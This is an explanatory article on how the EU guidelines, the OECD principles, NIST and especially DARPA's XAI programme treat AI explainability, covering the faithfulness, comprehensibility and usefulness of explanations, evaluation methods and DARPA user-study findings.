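# Explainability in government frameworks for trustworthy AI: the EU ethics guidelines, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the DARPA XAI programme

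## What explainability means and what makes an explanation good

Explainability is the ability of an AI system, or of the people who run it, to give an account of how or why the system produced an output. Governments have named it, along with properties such as safety, fairness and privacy, as part of what makes an AI system trustworthy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission included a version of explainability in its ethics guidelines, and EU legislation followed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published principles of explainable AI and then, in 2023, a voluntary risk framework that lists explainability among its criteria.

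Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. US banking regulators use the term for how an AI approach turns inputs into outputs, while Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority uses it for the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Interpretability generally means how far a person can understand a model or its output, though NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses the word only for the meaning of an output in its context. Transparency is broader than either and means the availability of information about a system, its data and its use. A bank can publish who built its scoring model and what data went into it, yet be unable to explain a particular refusal.

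### Why a model's output can lack an account

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules and can point to the one that produced a result. The developers of a learned model instead choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of variables in a web of dependent behaviours. An engineer can print every variable and still not know why the model produced a particular result. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the reasoning of language models remains unclear to users even as the models improve.

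A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term "black box" to both. Disclosure would immediately make a secret scorecard understandable, but would do little to make a deep neural network understandable.

A model with a good record may still need explaining, because its predictions can depend on conditions that change once people act on them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the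 care that produced the pattern, and no accuracy score on the old records would have revealed the danger. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) attributes the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, for example because they cannot list every way it might fail or everything that fairness demands. The paper sees no need for explanation where errors matter little or long use has established that a system works, and its examples include sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance.

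People want explanations for different reasons. Developers use them to find faults, and a survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Operators, such as loan officers or doctors, need to decide whether to follow a particular output. Auditors and regulators want evidence that a system meets its obligations. For the people affected, Wachter and colleagues list three aims: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that these needs can conflict, since an explanation formal enough for an auditor may not be simple enough for an end user. Guidance from insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, advises insurers to give auditors more technical detail than policyholders.

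### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. Under Lipton's strictest test, a person must be able to work through every step of the model, from inputs to prediction, in reasonable time. Size therefore matters as much as type, and Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or a linear formula with thousands of terms may be less readable than a compact neural network.

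A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after a model has been trained or has given its output. Rudin argues that such an account cannot be completely accurate, because if it matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader does not know which those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. A system that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record may give results that correlate with race, so a post-hoc method could reproduce its predictions with a rule about race that the system never used. Rudin recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

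That remedy has little downside only if readable models predict as well as opaque ones. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the view that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin argues that the difference is often negligible when the data come in columns with natural meanings. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors, but by Rudin's account three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains for images. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must itself be verified. Researchers had applied the label to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some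 words above others, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

### A refused loan

An invented example shows what the main types of explanation contain. A bank gives each loan applicant 40 points, adds 10 for each year in the current job, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and adds 5 for each thousand in savings. The pass mark is 50. One applicant has 2 years in the job, 3 missed payments and 1 thousand saved, and so scores 40 + 20 − 45 + 5 = 20, and the bank refuses the loan. An average applicant scores 80.

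| Input | Points per unit | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | +10 | 2 | 4 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −15 | 3 | 1 | −30 |
| Savings (thousands) | +5 | 1 | 3 | −10 |

The last column is a feature attribution, an explanation that states how much each input contributed to an output. Each entry is the input's weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average, which is the formula Lundberg and Lee give for linear models with independent inputs. The three entries add up to −60, the change from 80 to 20.

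A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. Here, one missed payment instead of three would have given 50 and a loan. This statement leaves out most of the rule but is still exactly true of it, so Rudin's argument against imitation models does not apply. Five years in the job, 7 thousand in savings, or 4 years in the job together with 3 thousand saved would also have given 50. Wachter and colleagues prefer the counterfactual that changes as little as possible, but the bank has to choose how to weigh a missed payment against a year of work. Wachter and colleagues also suggest that several counterfactuals may serve people better than one, and that it matters whether a person can change the factor involved.

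Attribution also involves a hidden choice of which applicant to use for comparison. Suppose that people who only just pass typically have 4 years in the job, 3 missed payments and 3 thousand saved. If the applicant is compared with them, the shares become −20, 0 and −10. Missed payments, the largest item in the table, drop out of the list of reasons, although neither the rule nor the applicant has changed.

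In most learned models, the effect of one input depends on the others, whereas in the bank's rule a missed payment always subtracts 15 points. Lundberg and Lee deal with this by switching inputs one at a time from unknown to known, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging each input's changes over every possible order. The averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

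The averaging can hide the most helpful fact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a risk score that rises by 4 points when a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit occur together, but not when only one is present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. In half of the orders, the history comes after the credit use and is assigned all 4 points. In the other half, the credit use comes second and is assigned all 4, so each averages 2. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the bank had the credit-use figure wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check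 it.

### Faithful, comprehensible, useful

An explanation can be good in three separate ways. Faithfulness is how correctly the explanation reflects what the system did. Comprehensibility is whether the intended reader understands it. Usefulness is whether it helps that reader do something better, such as catch an error or contest a decision. Sun similarly distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility and utility. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is, which differs from comprehensibility because people can find an explanation convincing without understanding it.

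The refused loan shows that an explanation can have one of these qualities and lack the others. If the bank sends the applicant the line 40 + 10a − 15b + 5c = 20 with no key to the letters, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but the applicant cannot understand it or act on it. Anyone could understand a letter that gave "income too low" as the reason, but the rule does not use income. An applicant who gets a raise and reapplies with nothing else changed will score 20 again.

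More strangely, an explanation can be useful while reflecting nothing about how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg construct an example in which a program highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions as a result. The bank's equivalent would be a code on the refusal that no clerk understands but that tends to appear on files with typing errors. Clerks who learn to recheck those files will catch mistakes.

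Mixed cases are probably more common. "We require five years in the same job" is clear, and the applicant can act on it, since three more years would bring the score to 50. But it misstates the rule, because somebody with two years in the job, one missed payment and savings of 1 thousand would pass. "Your missed payments counted most against you" is clear and, measured against the average applicant, faithful. It helps if the record is wrong, but an applicant who did miss the payments cannot go back and pay on time.

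An explanation that is clear but wrong may do more harm than none. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Designers are tempted to put clarity ahead of faithfulness. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection software, participants described written narratives as coherent and human-like but found highlighted words opaque and seemingly arbitrary. These remarks are evidence about comprehensibility alone, and the same paper warns of friendly stories only loosely related to what the model did.

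### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified evaluations by who takes part and what the participants do. Researchers still use this classification, for example in *XALIGN* (2026).

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. It gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive kind of evaluation. For example, loan officers would review actual applications with and without explanations, and the experimenter would count how many wrong refusals they caught in each case. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those from human-written explanations.

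Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can replace specialists. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's score from an applicant's details and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they name a change that would make the model approve a refused loan. They may also choose the better of two explanations, which is easy to run but measures preference more than understanding.

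Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher calculates a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a list. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy corresponds to something people need.

The three qualities do not fit this scheme equally well. Judging usefulness requires someone with a task to do, and judging comprehensibility requires at least a reader. Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to measure it, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so computation alone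 does not settle which explanation is more faithful.

### What force the official texts have

Governments have pursued explainability through instruments that differ in how far they bind people. A research programme such as DARPA's funds work towards stated goals and binds only the teams that accept the money. Ethics guidance such as the EU expert group's sets out what developers ought to do but carries no penalties. A voluntary risk framework such as NIST's gives organisations a procedure they may adopt in whole or in part. Laws create duties that authorities or courts can enforce.

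US credit law provides an example of a binding duty to explain. Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, lenders who refuse credit have had to state their principal reasons. The official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so they must be faithful. It requires little else, since lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted, and "length of residence" is an acceptable reason as it stands. The invented bank could write only "missed payments, years in job", with no weights or counterfactual. A lender may also choose the reasons in more than one way, such as by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. As the loan example showed, these two comparisons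 can produce different lists.

The same field shows that law can outlast guidance. Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB issued a circular in 2022 clarifying that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025 along with other guidance, but the duty survived because it rests on the statute and the regulation.

### The OECD principle

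Governments share a common reference point in the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries. Its council adopted them on 22 May 2019 in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from it a month later. By December 2023, eight non-members, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had also signed up, according to a document from the Austrian Federal Chancellery. The OECD revised the text in May 2024, partly to clarify what information the people behind an AI system should provide. Unlike an OECD Decision, a Recommendation does not legally bind members, but it expresses a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out.

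Principle 1.3 covers "transparency and explainability" together. It calls on everyone with an active role in an AI system's life to provide meaningful information, suited to the context and the state of the art, for four purposes. People should gain a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limits, and know when they are dealing with one, including at work. People affected by an output should get "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the data, factors, processes or logic behind it, so that they can understand it. People harmed by an output should be able to challenge it.

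Only the item on factors and logic concerns explainability in the narrow sense, and only that item carries the qualifier "where feasible and useful". The item on challenging an output does not, so a bank that followed the principle would give the refused applicant enough information to dispute the score even if it could not explain the logic that produced it. This is hard to do with a model nobody can interpret. The Recommendation defines "AI system" and "AI actors" but not transparency or explainability, and it includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful or whether its reader has understood it.

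## The DARPA programme: what it asked of an explanation and how it planned to test it

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme concentrated on one audience, people who work with an AI system and must decide whether to act on its output. The agency formulated the programme in 2015, and the four years of research began in 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016 and gave research groups until 1 November to bid.

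DARPA presented opacity as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and the programs could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed in messy real conditions. Machine learning worked better, but its models represent the world in their own internal terms. Gunning and Aha added in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that even the old traces had not given users what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

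### What a user should be able to answer

Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave. This definition covers much more than explaining a single output. A loan officer at the invented bank would need to know why the rule refused one applicant, which kinds of applicant it tends to misjudge, and how it would probably score the next file.

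David Gunning, the programme's manager, turned the definition into a list of questions in his slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). The list begins with "Why did you do that?" and includes "When can I trust you?", along with why the system did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, and how to correct an error. Most of these questions concern the system's general behaviour, so a feature attribution for one decision would not answer them.

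DARPA designed the programme for end users, such as intelligence analysts or operators of autonomous vehicles, rather than for people affected by a decision. Its list of questions does not include how to contest a decision. The OECD principle, by contrast, is largely about the people affected.

### Who did the work

DARPA divided the work among developers, psychologists and an evaluator. Eleven developer teams each had to build an explainable learned model and an explanation interface, meaning the text, pictures or dialogue that present the explanation to the user. A team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) reviewed psychological theories of explanation and advised the others on measurement. The Naval Research Laboratory, a government body separate from the developers, was the evaluator.

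Gunning told bidders in his slides to expect 8 to 12 developer teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost about $35 million to $88 million over four years, excluding the psychologists and the evaluator. These were planning figures, so actual spending may have differed.

The call suggested three technical strategies. Under "deep explanation", developers would alter a deep neural network so that it learned features people could recognise, or train a second network to produce explanations. Under "interpretable models", they would look for better ways to learn rule lists, causal models and other structured forms. Under "model induction", a kind of post-hoc explanation, they would probe a finished model from outside and infer an approximate, explainable version of it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update by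 Gunning (2017), names the teams and describes what each planned.

| Lead organisation | Challenge area | Planned explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Explanations arising directly from a deep network, and others adapted to the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | A causal model learned by experimenting on the trained system, presented as a narrative |
| UCLA | Both | Accounts of concepts, causes and counterfactuals, and utility |
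| Oregon State | Autonomy | Pictures and text for test pilots who must decide whether to accept a system |
| PARC | Autonomy | Interactive displays of a drone's states, actions and policies |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Interactive explanations of systems trained by reinforcement learning |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Evidence and written justifications for answers about images and films |
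| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Highlighted images, similar cases, and reasons for rejecting other answers |
| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Readable probabilistic models that users can correct |
| Texas A&M | Data analytics | A simple model trained to mimic a deep one |
| Rutgers | Data analytics | Training examples chosen for their likeness or unlikeness to the case |

These plans differ in how reliably their explanations reflect the model. A readable model like UT Dallas's is its own explanation, whereas Texas A&M's mimic is open to Rudin's objection that an imitation must sometimes be wrong. DARPA's call also invited looser methods, such as training a second network to explain the first without identifying the features the first one used, and using story generation to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning. One of Gunning's examples is a caption explaining that a bird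 is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. That description could be true of the bird even if the classifier had relied on the tree trunk behind it.

### Intelligence analysis and autonomous systems

Developers had to choose test problems from data analytics, autonomy or both. In data analytics, a system would sort through images, video and other data and recommend items to an intelligence analyst. In autonomy, a system would learn to carry out missions in a simulator, and an operator would decide how to use it in later missions. DARPA chose these areas because each matched a major branch of machine learning with a military need. Data analytics matched classification with intelligence analysis, and autonomy matched reinforcement learning (training by reward over a sequence of actions) with autonomous vehicles.

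According to the call, analysts receive many false alarms, have to notice when a model's performance drifts as conditions change, and spend time working out whether a recommended item supports or contradicts their hypothesis. Test operators have to judge whether a vehicle will cope with conditions its designers did not plan for. They need explanations of its higher-level choices, such as why it took one route over another. DARPA had little interest in explanations of low-level motor control.

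### Accuracy against explainability

DARPA justified its mixture of strategies by asserting in the call that there was "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable. Gunning and Aha later softened the claim, writing that "There seems to be" such a tension. Their chart places families of techniques by learning performance and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end. DARPA hoped to move the whole field towards models that were good at both, and meanwhile to give future developers a choice of trade-offs between them.

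Rudin reprints the chart as a "fictional" depiction. It isn't based on data, and its axes have no units, so readers can't tell how much accuracy is supposed to be lost for a given gain in explainability. Rudin also doubts that any fair experiment could produce it, since that would presumably mean comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. The chart also seems to represent a single run on a fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally look at their results, fix the data and try again.

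Rudin's main counterexample comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the researchers could read the models, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

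Gunning and Aha themselves call the chart "notional", so neither side treats it as evidence. The dispute is about whether the expectation behind it was sound, and there is a good argument that it was. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one that usually has to satisfy constraints on its form. Let *F* be the set of all models a developer could use, and *G* the smaller set that meets the constraint. Then

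lowest error in *F* ≤ lowest error in *G*,

because every model in *G* is also in *F*. A constraint can therefore never improve the best achievable accuracy on a given task and dataset, and it lowers that accuracy whenever no readable model captures the pattern.

Rudin's technique for learning rule lists minimises the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. Suppose λ is 0.01, one list has 5 rules and 30% errors, and another has 15 rules and 25% errors. Their scores are 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, so the algorithm selects the shorter, less accurate list. Rudin also accepts that finding the best readable model is computationally hard and takes expert knowledge. An organisation with little time may end up with a poor readable model even where a good one exists.

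The two sides of the inequality can be equal, however, and Rudin's evidence suggests that for tabular data they often nearly are. The inequality also applies to the best possible model, which training on limited data may not find. With a larger set of models to choose from, an algorithm has more ways to fit chance patterns in the training examples, so a constraint can improve accuracy on new cases. The inequality also assumes that the data stay fixed, whereas the gain in New York came from changing the data.

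Whether interpretability reduces accuracy therefore depends largely on the kind of data. DARPA's teams worked largely on images, video and simulated control. Interpretability is harder to define for images, and Rudin grants that deep learning has an advantage there, but maintains that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. DARPA had reason to expect a trade-off on many of its own problems. The chart, however, ranks techniques in general, and Rudin's examples count against that ranking for the tabular records used in loan and parole decisions. Rudin suggests that governments could require any organisation introducing a black-box model to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. A stricter version would forbid the black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well.

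### The evaluation plan

DARPA planned two phases. In the first, lasting 18 months, developers would demonstrate their systems on problems they chose themselves. In the second, lasting 30 months, they would work on common problems set by the evaluator, which would make it possible to compare the teams. In 2019, however, Gunning and Aha described the second-phase problems as chosen by the developers and the evaluator together.

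The evaluator would start each test by giving developers a problem, either training data or a simulator, and a description of the tasks users might face. The developers would train a model and add their explanation interface. People would then carry out a related task while the system gave them its decisions and explained them. The evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped, and would run existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface as a baseline.

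Gunning and Aha specify four experimental conditions:

- the new system without explanations;
- the new system with an explanation of every decision or action;
- the new system with partial explanations, to find out which features matter;
- a control condition using a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

The control guards against a misleading result. Suppose analysts sort alerts correctly 70% of the time with the new system alone, 76% with its explanations, and 80% with the opaque system. A study that compared only the first two conditions would show that the explanations help, but would miss that the analysts do better with the opaque system.

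DARPA also planned evaluations at three levels of cost. Developers could run automated checks at any time, recruit online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk perhaps monthly, and hold intensive sessions with people doing complex tasks once a year. These correspond roughly to Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally grounded, human-grounded and application-grounded evaluations. However, Gunning's notes to the 2016 slides refer to "surrogate users" in place of working analysts and operators, so even the annual sessions might not test explanations with the intended users in their actual jobs.

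### From explanation to better decisions

The IHMC team supplied a model of how an explanation is supposed to work. The explanation leads the user to revise their mental model, meaning their understanding of the AI system. A better mental model allows the user to perform better. It also replaces the user's initial trust or mistrust with appropriate trust, which leads to appropriate use.

DARPA's framework has measures for each stage. For satisfaction, users rate how clear and useful the explanation is. For the mental model, evaluators test whether users understand individual decisions and the system's strengths and weaknesses, and whether they can predict what it will do or know how to intervene. For performance, evaluators check whether explanations improve users' decisions, sometimes with artificial tasks designed to show what users have understood. For trust, they assess whether people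 will use the system appropriately in future. DARPA treated correctability, users' ability to identify and correct the system's errors, as extra credit. It thought correcting errors would be beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

One stage does not necessarily lead to the next. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), the IHMC team's guide to measurement, treats the links between stages as hypotheses. It cites earlier research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. An updated version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls the early diagram "deficient" as a psychological model and notes that people rarely make sense of a complex system in one pass.

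None of DARPA's five measures directly tests faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model did, although Hoffman (2019) included fidelity among the criteria for a good explanation in the research literature. The prediction tasks test it indirectly, because a user who believes a false account will often predict wrongly. Task performance is a weaker check, because the random highlighting that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would pass it by improving decisions.

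### The scales for satisfaction, understanding and trust

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the goodness of an explanation from the user's satisfaction with it. To judge goodness, researchers who did not build the system complete a yes-or-no checklist, with items such as whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it helps a person use the tool. To measure satisfaction, people who have worked with the system rate similar statements on a five-point scale. The 2023 version of this scale has seven statements, on topics including understanding, detail, completeness and usefulness.

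The evidence behind the satisfaction scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues showed nine draft statements to 35 people at a DARPA meeting, mostly researchers, and asked whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Agreement, scored from −1 to +1, averaged 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among respondents with doctorates, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. A statement about irrelevant details confused many respondents. The scale was internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86), meaning that answers to its items tended to rise and fall together.

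Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so the test does not show that the scale would detect a fluent, plausible but false explanation. The 2023 paper warns that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

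For that reason the mental model needs its own test. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen methods, including asking people to predict outputs, draw a diagram, teach the system back to the researcher, or find planted mistakes in an explanation. Researchers can then compare a user's account with an expert's. For example, an expert explanation of cruise control breaks down into ten concepts, seven relations and six complete statements. The share of these that a user reproduces indicates how complete their understanding is. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because in one earlier study people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. To save effort, researchers could first test the mental models of 10 to 12 participants. If good mental models went with good performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

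Users also fill in a checklist of reasons why they wanted an explanation, for instance that the system surprised them or that they wanted to know what it would do next. Hoffman and colleagues included it because explanations that overwhelm people with detail or leave no room for questions can suppress curiosity and so reinforce a mistaken understanding.

Trust was the hardest thing to measure, because DARPA wanted users to have the right amount of it. The eight statements in the 2023 trust scale mainly measure how much trust a person has. One is that the tool is very reliable and can be counted on "to be correct all the time". Strong agreement raises the score, even though it would be a mistake with almost any learned model. To find out whether users rely on the system appropriately, an evaluator has to count how often they follow its correct recommendations and override its incorrect ones.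 Hoffman and colleagues also advised measuring trust repeatedly during a session, since one strange error can destroy it and later experience may restore it.

None of the scales has a pass mark. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate would be miraculous in spinal surgery but barely acceptable in carpal tunnel surgery. They conclude that "Metrics come from policy", since a threshold can't be derived from the measurement itself. DARPA's call sets no threshold for explanation effectiveness either, so a government that adopted these measures would still have to decide how much understanding, or how many caught errors, is enough.

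## What DARPA's tests with users found

About 12,700 people took part in the DARPA programme's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing by Matt Turek, who led the programme after Gunning and co-wrote its 2021 retrospective. Researchers supervised 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

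### The programme's general findings

Users preferred AI systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. According to Turek, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough for an explanation to help. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in edge cases (unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle). Results could change over time.

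Turek states each finding in one line, without effect sizes, and cites a May 2019 report on the programme's first phase. The findings are patterns across very different experiments and don't show how much an explanation typically helps.

The invented bank can illustrate two of them. If its clerks already judge 95 of 100 refusals correctly, even a perfect explanation can correct only 5 judgements. If they judge 60 correctly, it could correct 40. Explanations also take mental effort to use, which can offset their benefit. Suppose a quarter of refusals are wrong, and a clerk who spends 3 minutes on each file catches half of the wrong ones. In an hour the clerk checks 20 files, 5 of them wrong, and catches 2.5 on average. If explanations raise the catch rate to 70% but each file now takes 5 minutes, the clerk checks 12 files, 3 of them wrong, and catches 2.1 on average, which is fewer mistakes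 per hour despite the better review of each file.

Experimenters will probably find a larger benefit from explanations when the AI makes many errors than when it is nearly always right. People who would have followed a correct recommendation anyway gain little from an explanation of it, so most of the benefit comes from cases where they should overrule the system.

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of video recognition, cites an earlier experiment in which the order in which users saw correct and incorrect outputs affected their understanding and performance more than the explanations did.

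### A game assistant with planted faults

Charles River Analytics wanted to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning and began with one that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report that the agent usually finished most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers hoped to produce counterfactual explanations, for instance that the agent had turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on.

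When Druce and colleagues removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited or moved the player elsewhere, the agent's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing between moves. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what he would have done in a different scene. A spectator could easily have given a convincing but false account of the agent's tactics.

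The team then moved to StarCraft 2, a strategy game in which players command armies. Its first attempt had limited success because the agent's behaviour was too varied to explain in about an hour to someone with no background in AI. In the final study, participants defended a base with an AI helper that they could use or ignore. The researchers deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. One planted fault made it stop fighting and walk towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

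The researchers recruited people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the game. They measured how participants played alone, with the helper before any explanation, and with the helper after studying explanations of recorded games. The explanation screen showed the helper's actions, the factors that led to them (such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map), and its estimate of how well it would perform.

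Druce and colleagues found that participants understood the helper better and played better after receiving explanations, but did not improve significantly without them. Participants made better choices about when to use the helper, and many learned to work around its faults by positioning their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, because participants had to act on what they had understood. The researchers had planted the faults, so they also knew what caused each failure.

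However, the participants received a lot of teaching along with the explanations. An experimenter led them through a tutorial, and they read the explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning. The faults were short rules, which are probably easier to explain than most natural failures. The games with explanations also came last, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

Some participants still had wrong ideas about the AI. Several decided after a few failures that it was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. Many attributed human motives to the AI, with comments such as "It is scared of the big enemies."

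Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI may produce better results in a team than a more capable one that people find hard to predict. This supports using readable models even where they are less accurate, though Rudin argued that for many problems they need not be less accurate.

### Four sets of explanations and no clear winner

Oregon State University's team compared types of explanation in an experiment with 124 people, described in Dodge, Anderson and colleagues' *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. Participants watched an AI-controlled tank choose which of four areas to attack. One group received no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system. A third saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each action, and a fourth saw both.

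Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions by the AI before seeing what it did. Everyone outside the control group was also shown why the AI made each decision. At the end of the two-hour session, participants described in writing how the AI worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only the group given both types of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions of the AI than the group given none. Reward bars helped people predict the AI's decisions more than saliency maps did, but every group's success varied widely from one decision to the next. Dodge and colleagues found no evidence that any group got better at predicting during the session. An evaluation based only on the written descriptions would therefore have made the explanations look much more successful than one based only on the predictions.

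In a study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional ways of scoring participants' predictions can produce misleading results. Counting answers as right or wrong, for example, treats a near miss the same as a wild guess.

The Oregon State team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent model of the AI because the AI had no coherent model itself. The team built a new agent that chose its moves in a StarCraft-based game by predicting future states and searching through them. The search produced a tree of possible moves and outcomes, which the researchers could show to users. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 remarks that used the explanation to discuss the AI's reasoning. The 11 who saw explanations of an agent that did not look ahead made 20 such remarks. The difference is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of better understanding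 because the tree also gave students more to remark on.

### After-Action Review for AI

Watching these participants, the researchers realised that people had to invent a way of using the explanations while also trying to understand the AI. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to learn from training exercises. In their version, AAR/AI, a facilitator explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the AI then states what happened, explains why and records what they have learned. The assessor finishes by drawing lessons from all the decisions together.

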